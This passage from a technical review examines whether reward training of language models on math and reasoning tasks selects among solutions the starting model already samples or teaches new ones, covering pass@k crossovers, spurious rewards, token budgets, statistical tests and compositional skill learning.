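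Borrowing tokens also preserved more variety than using the reward-trained model alone. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the reward-trained model and 61.6% for the starting model. Its lead over the reward-trained model was 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its 5.9-point lead over the starting model could be due to chance (95% interval −0.3 to 10.7). Randomly choosing one of the two models to write each whole response, with the odds set to give the same pass@1, solved only 61.5%. So the reward-trained model's choices can be useful on problems it does not solve by itself, and most of the gain in accuracy is available without losing so much variety. However, the combination used more computing power per attempt because it ran both models at every step.

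### Training once on the starting model's own attempts

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, present similar evidence as proof that reward training is "sparse policy selection". They compared four reward-trained models, two of which shared a starting model, with their starting models on MATH500. In each comparison, the two models' most likely next tokens differed at 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the starting model's prediction was uncertain. At those positions, the trained model's top token ranked about second in the starting model on average. It fell outside the starting model's top five at no more than 0.12% of all positions.

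Replacing the starting model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, but the test's design nearly guarantees this result. Both models always chose their most likely token, so after the replacements every token is the one the trained model would have written. The test shows how few positions differ, but it cannot show that the starting model supplied most of the reasoning. The token-borrowing experiment on AIME is better evidence because it sampled 96% of the tokens from the starting model.

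Finding that each token ranks near the top of the starting model's choices is also weak evidence against discovery. If a response needs 100 choices that each have a probability of 20%, the starting model will make all of them about once in 10^70 attempts, even though each choice is among its top few.

Akgül and colleagues built a training method called ReasonMaxxer on these findings. It samples a few hundred of the starting model's responses to tens of problems, marks them against an answer key, and keeps only the problems with both right and wrong responses. It then raises the probability of tokens from the right responses and lowers that of tokens from the wrong ones, but only where the starting model was unsure. The researchers report that this matches or exceeds full reward training on six mathematics benchmarks, at about a thousandth of the cost.

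ReasonMaxxer rewards correctness, although it is described as free of reinforcement learning. It omits the repeated cycle in which the model trains on attempts by its own improved versions. If a single batch of attempts from the starting model is enough to match the usual gains on these benchmarks, those gains did not depend on gradually reaching solutions that the starting model almost never samples. This is good evidence that training on mathematics problems of this kind selects among solutions the starting model already samples, but it does not apply to tasks like Manufactoria, where the first batch would contain no correct attempts.

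### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with weaker ones or ones that carried no useful information about correctness. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

| What training rewarded | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
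| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can strengthen habits a model already has, because GRPO limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. Without that limit, random rewards would raise and lower the probability of every response equally often, and the changes would cancel out on average. Suppose the limit is a 20% change in either direction. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, further increases stop but decreases still count, so random rewards push it back down on average. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, they push it back up. A token that starts at 5% can reach either limit, but one that starts at 90% can never rise by 20%, so it only gets the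 upward push. Common choices therefore tend to become more common, much as they would at a lower temperature.

This raises accuracy only if the common habit is a good one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through problems by writing Python code, which it does not run. It did so in 65% of its responses before training and in more than 90% after training with spurious rewards. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. If those success rates stayed fixed, increasing the share of responses with code from 65% to 90% would add about 8 points to accuracy, and increasing it to 100% would add only 11.5. The switch to code therefore explains at most about half of the 21-point gain from random rewards.

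Rewarding wrong answers could work in a similar way. The model often gave these wrong answers, so responses that reached them may still have followed its usual methods and format. Rewarding those responses can favor complete, orderly solutions over garbled ones, even though the answers are wrong.

Some of the gain needed no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt. This supports Chandak and colleagues' criticism that the starting score was too low. With Hochlehnert and colleagues' figure of 64.3% as the baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21 points to about 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29 to about 14. These figures are rough because the test setups differed, but they suggest that correct rewards add substantially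 more, relative to random rewards, than the original comparison implied.

The effect also depended heavily on the model family. Rewards for wrong answers helped both the general-purpose and the mathematical Qwen2.5 models, although smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models usually gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. The two OLMo models improved significantly only when training rewarded correct answers. Karan and Du's best evidence for power sampling on mathematics came from the same Qwen2.5 family, and they used Shao and colleagues' training code for their comparison. Their results may therefore reflect what those models had already learned more than the effects of reward training in general.

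Another possible explanation is that the models saw the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this area to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate memorized answers in Qwen2.5 models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that random rewards mainly change how concentrated the model's probabilities are. Both explanations could be true, because concentrating a model's probabilities helps most when its most likely answer is one it has memorized.

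The 2025 AIME is a useful check because its problems appeared after the models' training data ended. On the 2024 AIME, rewarding answers at random and rewarding wrong answers each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On the 2025 problems, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

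## Whether the starting model overtakes when many attempts are allowed

Reward training concentrates a model's attempts on fewer kinds of answer, so solutions that were already rare may become rarer. If so, the starting model, given enough attempts, would solve problems that its reward-trained version misses.

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported such a crossover, which became the main evidence cited for the selection view. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with versions of the same models trained by GRPO. For programming and for problems with diagrams, they used starting models that developers had already fine-tuned. The largest number of attempts per problem (k) was between 128 and 1,024, depending on the test.

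The reward-trained models led at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO, two trained models with strong AIME scores, began nearly 30 points ahead on the 2024 exam but fell behind as k increased.

Longer training made the loss worse. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

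| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps improved pass@1 about equally on the training problems and the new ones, and reduced coverage only slightly. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones, where pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. Most of the coverage loss therefore came after the pass@1 gains on new problems had slowed.

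Even in this study, the crossover did not always appear. Yue and colleagues also tried six training algorithms on these problems. Three matched or slightly beat the starting model's pass@256 on the new problems, and all six beat it on MATH500. However, all six trained models had a pass@1 on the new problems at least 40 points below the starting model's pass@256, so they still could not reliably solve in one attempt many of the problems the starting model could solve in 256.

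The trained model still had lower coverage than the starting model at large k, even at a temperature high enough to make its output as varied. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised coverage at every k.

### Were the successful solutions already there?

Yue and colleagues went further and argued that the starting model could already produce the trained model's solutions. On the 2024 AIME, their 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. The overlap is striking, but the two models differ on only four problems. If each of those four had been equally likely to favor either model, all four would have favored the starting model one time in 16.

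The researchers also read solutions by hand to check whether the starting model had reached right answers by luck. On GSM8K, each model had 25 problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. For the AIME, the researchers first removed 12 problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, the starting model had a sound solution to five of the six they could judge, and the trained model to four of six.

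The last check used perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues used the starting model's probabilities to calculate the perplexity of 16 responses from each model. The trained model's responses were about as predictable as the starting model's most predictable responses.

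However, an average over tokens can hide a few unlikely choices. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens contains five choices that the starting model would make only 1% of the time. These choices raise the perplexity by about 2%, but the starting model would make all five only once in ten billion attempts. The hand-read solutions are better evidence because the starting model produced them.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Reward training corrected the model's most likely answer on 29 GSM8K problems, and the starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But GSM8K is easy, and the starting model solved these problems 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, so the test had little chance of finding problems the starting model couldn't solve.

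### Counting what training gains and loses

A trained model's coverage can fall even when it gains new solutions, because it may lose more than it gains. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted gains and losses separately in *The Invisible Leash?*. They allowed at least 4,096 attempts per mathematics problem, at least 1,024 on other tasks, and up to 16,384 on some logic puzzles.

| Reward-trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
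|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. The imbalance for ProRL v2 is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the one for Phi-4. If each of the 39 problems that only one of the two models solved were a coin flip, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 23 would occur about a third of the time.

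The gains are small, but they matter to the argument. ProRL's came partly from puzzles such as one-dimensional pattern completion, though it got worse at others, such as counting animals' legs. OLMo 2, whose starting model solved the smallest share of the mathematics problems, gained the most. About a tenth of the problems it solved after training were ones the starting model had not solved. This fits the discovery view's claim that training can find more when the starting model has had little relevant practice.

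### Answers that a model can guess

Wu and colleagues give the 2024 AIME as an example of lost coverage. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems (93.3%) and ProRL solved 25 (83.3%).

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, though, so random guessing would solve 12% of the problems within 128 attempts, 64% within 1,024 and more than 99.9% within 8,192. Both models did worse than random guessing because they kept repeating the same answers. At this k, the comparison reflects how varied a model's answers are at least as much as how well it reasons.

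In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) found an even clearer case in a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers. Random guessing would solve 97% of these problems within 100 attempts. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved all of them within 8,192 attempts.

They propose counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a share τ of its attempts. If G(τ) is the fraction of problems that meet this standard, then

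pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

Pass@k is a weighted average, over τ from 0 to 1, of G(τ), the share of problems that the model solves with probability greater than τ. At k = 1, every value of τ has the same weight. At k = 128, 95% of the weight falls on values of τ below 2.3%. Success rates that low can come from lucky guesses or from sound solutions that the model rarely produces, and pass@k doesn't distinguish between them.

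On a harder version of the probability problems, the starting model was well ahead when many attempts were allowed, but the share of problems it solved fell sharply when a problem counted as solved only if at least 2.5% of attempts succeeded. Across five types of problem that differed from those in training, the share that the model solved at least 20% of the time rose from 14.9% to 22.7% after GRPO training, and the share it solved at least 80% of the time rose from 1.1% to 12.0%.

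A threshold has its own bias, because it discards a sound solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts along with the guesses. To find out whether the starting model can produce a solution at all, researchers need to keep these rare solutions and check them another way. Reading them by hand helps, and so does using programming problems, where a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues' programming curves looked much like their mathematics curves, which suggests that guessing does not fully explain why the starting model overtakes.

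### Why error bars do not establish a crossing

A crossover can also be noise. Suppose a chart shows the trained model ahead at k = 1 and slightly behind from k = 60 to k = 128, with an error bar at each point. Pass@100 and pass@101 come from the same attempts at the same problems, so their errors are almost identical. All the points from k = 60 to k = 128 may therefore amount to little more than one observation.

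Each error bar also covers only a single k, so it can't establish a crossing, which requires the trained model to be ahead at one k and behind at a larger one. Checking 128 values of k makes it more likely that one bar will fall below zero by chance. Correcting for 128 separate tests would be too strict, because the tests overlap so much.

Chen Yang therefore tests the whole curve at once. For each problem, the method calculates the trained model's pass@k minus the starting model's, then averages over problems to get

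D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the starting model

Using the same problems for both models removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty. The method simulates chance variation 4,000 times by multiplying each problem's deviation from the average by a random number. Each problem keeps the same random number at every number of attempts, k, which preserves the correlation between neighboring points. This gives a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. A crossing counts as supported only if the whole band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

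Chen Yang applied this test to nine public models, including the four main mathematics models from Yue and colleagues' study, on 1,000 mathematics problems with budgets of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. For all four, the curves visibly crossed at k between 25 and 74, but only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed the test, and its band was less than 0.1 points from zero.

Even that result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing nine models. Nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm, so each test needs a stricter threshold, and none of the nine met it.

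Crossovers may still have occurred. For ProRL with a 16,000-token budget, Chen Yang estimated that the test had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss as small as the one in the data, and that raising this chance to 80% would take 8,000 problems. The four curves that Yue and colleagues relied on all dip below zero, which is still some evidence of crossovers, although all four come from tests on the same problems.

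For a fixed total number of attempts, using more problems with fewer attempts at each makes the loss much easier to detect. If about a million attempts were split evenly between DeepScaleR and its starting model, the chance of detecting the loss would be 88% with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts per problem per model, but 49% with 1,000 problems and 512 attempts. Large-k studies that use the 30 problems of a single AIME are therefore an inefficient way to detect it.

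### The token budget can hide or create a crossover

DeepScaleR's result depended on how many tokens each attempt could use. These are its leads over its starting model on the same 1,000 problems:

| Token budget | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | No |
| 16,000 | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | No |
| 32,000 | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | Yes |

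When the starting model runs out of tokens before finishing its attempts, its measured coverage (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) falls, just as its single-attempt score does in Shan Yang's comparison. A higher token limit therefore shrinks the trained model's advantage at k = 1 and can show the starting model overtaking it at larger k.

A short token limit can also make a trained model fall behind its starting model. On programming problems with 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL showed no supported crossing. With 2,000 tokens, both fell behind their starting model at every number of attempts up to 64, because they ran out of tokens more often than it did. A trained model's lead is equally hard to interpret if its starting model rarely finishes. One 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model led its starting model at every number of attempts up to 128, but the starting model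 failed to finish 78% of its attempts.

To reduce both this problem and overlap with training data, Chen Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set and gave each model 128 attempts with about 32,000 tokens. The last two columns are calculated from the published totals.

| Reward-trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Only the trained model solves | Only the starting model solves |
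|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 | 21 | 22 |

The evidence indicates that the starting models overtook both trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, beginning somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. It does not show either trained 7-billion-parameter model falling behind its starting model. Size may not explain the difference, since the developers also used different data and methods.

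A loss could still appear with more attempts. Wu and colleagues allowed thousands of attempts at each mathematics problem and found that Skywork solved 2 problems its starting model did not, but failed on 34 that the starting model solved. A model is more likely to guess a correct answer with that many attempts, so the two studies do not directly conflict.

### Reward training against worked solutions

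Public models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of a crossover, so Chen Yang trained several copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four received 100 GRPO updates, with different group sizes or a weaker KL penalty. A fifth received supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to 1,405 problems from the same pool.

The test used 3,000 new problems. Every model made 256 attempts at each, then 4,096 fresh attempts at the 700 problems that were hardest for at least one model.

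All four GRPO models fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, where they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. The fine-tuned model stayed ahead of the starting model throughout and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 attempts. But GRPO did much better on a single attempt, where the version with groups of eight gained 23 points in pass@1, compared with 12 from fine-tuning.

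The evidence for the GRPO loss is weaker than the four similar curves suggest. Only the version with groups of eight had a supported crossing, and at k = 4,096 the bands for all four included zero. The runs also had at most 1/17 as many updates as DeepScaleR or ProRL.

The comparison still helps explain changes in coverage. On a separate set of 1,000 problems, the starting model gave an average of 18 different answers per problem in 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model about 9, and the GRPO models about 4. Variety alone does not determine coverage, since the fine-tuned model's coverage rose even though its answers became less varied. The worked solutions it was trained on supplied information that the model's own attempts did not.

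Chen Yang also tried to predict the results at 4,096 attempts from the first 256 and could not even tell gains from losses this way, so claims about thousands of attempts need to be tested by running that many. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% and one with 0.001% will both usually show no success in 256 attempts. With 4,096 attempts, the model has a 98% chance of solving the first and a 4% chance of solving the second.

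### How gains on some problems can cost others

Under the ideal formula for reward training, the success rate rises on every problem, so the formula does not predict that the starting model will overtake the trained one when many attempts are allowed. When that happens, the cause must be something the formula leaves out.

Training can have opposite effects on problems that the starting model solves equally often. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Chen Yang traced the supported crossovers, where the starting model overtakes the trained one as more attempts are allowed, to a small minority of problems like the second, on which the trained model had settled on a wrong answer.

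Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers an explanation: problems share strategies, so a change that helps one problem can hurt another. In Liu's model, w_j is the share of attempts that use strategy j, and q_xj is the chance that this strategy solves problem x. The model's success rate on the problem is

p_x = w₁q_x1 + w₂q_x2 + … + w_Mq_xM

As in Chen, Li and Zou's two-step model, training can change only the share of attempts that use each strategy. It favors strategies with higher average success across all problems, and the shares are the same for every problem.

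Suppose strategy A always solves nine problems out of ten and never the tenth, while strategy B always solves the tenth and none of the others. Training raises the share of attempts that use A from 0.60 to 0.99.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each of the nine problems | 60% | 99% |
| Success rate on the tenth problem | 40% | 1% |
| Pass@1 | 58% | 89% |
| Pass@3 | 92.1% | 90.3% |
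| Pass@10 | 99.9% | 91% |

Before training, ten attempts will almost always include both strategies. After training, they include B only about 10% of the time, so the tenth problem usually goes unsolved. The starting model overtakes the trained one when each is allowed three attempts.

Liu proves that some loss is unavoidable if each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems, an assumption called exclusive specialization. The strategies' shares always add up to 1, so raising one lowers another, and the model becomes less likely to solve the problems that only the lowered strategy can solve. Any gain in pass@1 therefore comes with a lower success rate on some problems.

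A loss on some problems doesn't guarantee a crossover, because the average pass@k at large k depends mostly on the hardest problems, and the loss may fall on easier ones that the model still solves often enough. Liu's proof of a crossover therefore also requires that all the strategies that solve the hardest problems have below-average success overall. The example meets this condition because only B can solve the tenth problem, which is the hardest.

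A developer could limit the damage by requiring the model to keep some fraction of its original success rate on every problem. If it must keep half of its 40% success rate on the tenth problem, A's share can rise only to 0.80. Pass@1 then reaches 74% instead of 89%, but pass@10 is still 98.9%. If the model may not get worse on any problem, A's share cannot change and pass@1 does not improve.

### When a better strategy removes the loss

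The assumption fails if some strategy works on every problem. For example, a third strategy, C, might always solve all ten problems, with starting shares of 55% for A, 35% for B and 10% for C. The model then solves each of the first nine problems 65% of the time and the tenth 45% of the time. If training raises C to 90% and lowers A to 6% and B to 4%, those rates rise to 96% and 94%. Because the success rate rises on every problem, the trained model leads at every k.

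C does not have to be the best strategy for every problem. Liu gives an example with three problems, each with a different best strategy. A succeeds on them 100%, 90% and 50% of the time; B succeeds 90%, 100% and 50%; and C succeeds 96%, 96% and 100%. If C takes three points of share from A for every two it takes from B, the success rate stays the same on the first problem and rises on the other two.

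Training may cause a temporary loss on the way to C, though. In the example with ten problems, A's average success is 90% and C's is 100%, so reward favors C only slightly over A, and A starts with a much larger share. Under Liu's update rule, the success rate on the tenth problem first falls from 45% to about 23% as B disappears, and recovers only as C replaces A. A developer who stopped early would see a loss that more training would have reversed. The coverage that Yue and colleagues measured was still falling after 450 steps, which could mean either that training stopped too early or that the model lacked general strategies.

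Liu concludes that reinforcement can only move along the boundary of what a model can reason about, not widen it. The theorem doesn't support a claim this strong, because it assumes that each strategy's success rate is fixed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reward training can raise that rate, and a large enough increase can make up for a strategy being used less often.

### What a crossover means for ability

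The worked example also shows why a crossover is weak evidence about what a model can do. After training, the model still solves the tenth problem in 1% of its attempts, so 500 attempts would include a success 99% of the time. Training made the solution rarer without eliminating it. The lower success rate matters in practice to someone who can run ten attempts and has a way to check them, but much less to a user who takes the first answer.

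Training may add something even if the starting model overtakes the trained one when given more attempts. The evidence supported such a crossover for DeepScaleR, which still solved 12 problems that its starting model missed in 128 attempts, although some of these could be luck. A trained model can also lead at every number of attempts tested without having discovered anything, if the starting model keeps running out of tokens or the trained model has become more reliable on problems that both can solve.

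This last possibility is important for tasks with many steps. Yue and colleagues suggested that models might get past the limits found in their study by acting over several turns and learning from the results. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on such tasks, including programming with feedback, database queries and moving across a grid with holes. The trained models stayed ahead of the starting models with up to 128 attempts, much as the reward-trained model did in AuXSpec with up to 256.

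The trained models' lead depended on having enough turns. With eight attempts per task and a tight limit on turns, the lead shrank, and the starting model did better on some tasks. The researchers put both models in identical situations and compared their next steps. The trained model chose the better step in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of grid situations. After the researchers inserted a mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had mainly taught the models to recover from errors, which takes extra turns.

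Better recovery can produce a large gap in coverage even if the model learns no new kind of step. If a task requires 30 recoveries and training raises the chance of each from 60% to 85%, the chance of completing the task within 128 attempts rises from almost zero to 62%. The usual test would count this as discovery, although the starting model could already make each recovery more often than not.

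## When reward training teaches new combinations of known skills

Some problems need several skills in combination, unlike a task with 30 recoveries, which repeats one skill. A model may know how to apply a function f and a function g, yet never correctly work out f(g(x)), which applies f to the result of g. If reward training teaches it to do this, supporters of the selection view can say that the model already had both parts and only learned to use them together. Supporters of the discovery view can say that the starting model never produced the whole. The two sides differ on whether to count the parts or the whole, but experiments have also produced conflicting results on the more basic question of whether reward training can teach a combination at all.

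### Small gains per step

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the model solves the problem with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and will usually fail in all of 128 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 0.95, which is less than double, the probability of solving the problem rises about 600-fold, to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

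Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that this is how reward training produces new abilities. They invented problems in four algebraic systems, one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. A model's accuracy on whole problems correlated with the product of its accuracies on the separate steps, with correlations ranging from 0.69 to 0.96. This is good evidence that accuracy per step matters, but the product can correlate highly with the success rate without equalling it.

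The multiplication also takes for granted that the model attempts every step, in the right order.

### Functions inside functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested that assumption with 25 functions that change a string of letters, such as one that removes repeated neighboring letters and another that removes the vowels. Each had a meaningless name such as func_16. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first solved problems with the functions' definitions in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so that it had to memorize what each function did.

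Copies of this model then received reward training with the definitions hidden. One copy was trained on single functions and another on pairs. The test problems combined functions left out of this second stage.

Practice on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If combining them took no further skill, the model would solve about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. It did far worse:

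| Second stage of training | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on triples |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on its own correct attempts at pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reward training on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Some functions lengthen the string, which makes the next step harder, but the models' mistakes suggest that combining functions was a bigger problem. On triples, more than half of the responses from the model that had practiced single functions ignored the combination, for instance by working out only one function. More than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After reward training on pairs, no response ignored the combination, and most of the remaining failures were errors in applying a single function.

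The middle row of the table is puzzling because this simple form of reward training worked well on the parity task. The contrast may come from details of the algorithm, such as GRPO also lowering the probability of wrong attempts, so it does not show that reward succeeds where imitation fails.

With many attempts, the results depended on the number of functions in the problem. On single functions and pairs, the starting model nearly caught up with the trained one, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. On problems with five functions, a model trained on both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. By the usual standard, this growing lead counts as discovery. But the starting model could already solve many pairs given enough attempts, so reward training had correct combinations to strengthen from the beginning.

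Some of what the model learned carried over to the number puzzle Countdown. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on the basics of Countdown as well as on the string functions. It solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reward training on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although none of the reward training used Countdown. A model that had practiced pairs but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

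### Two experiments that found no such gain

Krishnamurthy and colleagues reached a different conclusion with their arithmetic modulo 11. They chained problems together, so that the answer to one part became a number in the next. Fine-tuning included some two-part chains for one copy of their 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only separate problems for another. Both copies then received reward training on chains of three to five parts. The copy fine-tuned on two-part chains improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, even though it could solve the separate problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

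Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, also found that reward training failed when the models had seen no examples of combined operations. The models had to find the program that turns one colored grid into another, using a language with 119 basic operations. When they had been fine-tuned only on one-operation programs, GRPO produced no correct two-operation programs. Adding 250 two-operation examples to the fine-tuning data raised the share of two-operation problems solved within 64 attempts from 0% to 33.6%.

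The examples helped only if they required two operations. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally does not, because it is the same as rotating the grid by 180 degrees. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on examples with this kind of shortcut solved 0.6% of the test problems, compared with 18.3% when fine-tuned on examples without them. Applying GRPO after fine-tuning on the examples without shortcuts added about 2 points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more. It did not improve results on programs with three or four operations.

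### When a right answer can teach the steps before it

A theory from February 2026 helps to explain these differences. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, describe a model that chooses one of several known operations at each step, and whose reward depends only on the final answer. For each choice, they define the task-advantage ratio:

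ρ = (chance of a right answer if the model makes this choice) / (chance of a right answer if it makes another)

Training makes a choice more likely when ρ is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. So training reinforces a correct step only if that step makes a correct final answer more likely, given how well the model currently handles the other steps.

If every correct step keeps a fixed advantage, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the solution's length. A solution twice as long then takes about four times as many updates. This can happen when a model sometimes recovers from its mistakes. If each wrong step halves the chance of a right answer, each correct step has a ratio of 2, however long the solution is. Training can then improve all the steps at once, even if the starting model almost never gets every one right in the same attempt. (The count of updates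 leaves out failed attempts, because the analysis samples each problem until an attempt succeeds. Real training would also have to pay for the failures.)

Other problems, such as a harder version of the parity task, offer almost no advantage. In this version, only some of the numbers count toward the product, and the model must discover which. Any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, and a correct choice about one number helps only if all the other choices are correct too. For a string of 20 numbers and a model that starts by choosing at random, the ratio exceeds 1 by only about one part in 500,000. Learning time grows exponentially with the length of the string.

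The result of training also depends on the starting model. In another of Barzilai and colleagues' examples, the model makes two choices between A and B. Choosing A twice is always right, choosing B twice is right half the time, and mixing them is always wrong. Let p be the starting chance of choosing A at each step. A first choice of A then succeeds with probability p, and a first choice of B succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, so A is the better first choice only if p is above 1/3. A model that starts with a 40% chance of choosing A learns to be right every time, while one that starts at 30% learns to choose B twice and is right half the time.

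### How both results can be right

A right answer is stronger evidence of combined skills in the string experiments than in the arithmetic ones. A random string is almost never correct, so a model that gets a pair of functions right has nearly always applied both. In arithmetic modulo 11, a random answer is right one time in 11, so more than half of all groups of eight random guesses would include a correct one. Rewarding a lucky guess teaches the model nothing about combining the skills.

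Suppose the model links each later part correctly 10% of the time, and that any mistake leads to a random answer. If q is the chance that all the remaining parts succeed, the ratio for solving the first part correctly is 1 + 10q:

| Parts in the chain | Chance that the remaining parts all succeed | Ratio for a correct first part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2 |
| 3 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 1.001 |

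Krishnamurthy and colleagues started reward training on combinations of three parts, where the advantage in this example is already small. Yuan and colleagues started with two functions, which their model could sometimes combine. Both results can be right if reward training works only when the starting model already combines skills often enough for correct combinations to stand out. Ma and Anand's result fits this explanation too, because their model never combined two operations correctly before it saw examples.

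This explanation is plausible but untested, and the experiments differ in other ways. Yuan and colleagues used a larger model, whose training data probably included a lot of code with functions inside functions. They also fine-tuned it on its own solutions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead fine-tuned their model for up to 20 passes over 2,048 solutions in a fixed format, which may have suppressed other ways of solving problems. A direct test would first reward-train the arithmetic model on two-part chains, without any composed examples.

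*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to support the stronger claim that separate skills are enough. The researchers invented biographies and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer questions about them. The two skills were recalling facts from training and reading facts in the prompt, and the combined questions required both. For instance, to name the occupation of an editor's business partner, the model might read in the prompt who the editor is, then recall the partner and the partner's occupation.

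| Fine-tuning data | Familiar chains of relations | New chains | Chains with a relation new to the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Reward training on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled the accuracy of the first model, which had learned both skills separately, in all three columns. Models that had learned only one of the skills improved much less. Models fine-tuned on a small number of combined questions also improved much less, even though they started at a similar level. The first model still led its starting model at 512 attempts, but when reward training followed fine-tuning on combined questions, the lead disappeared by about 32 attempts.

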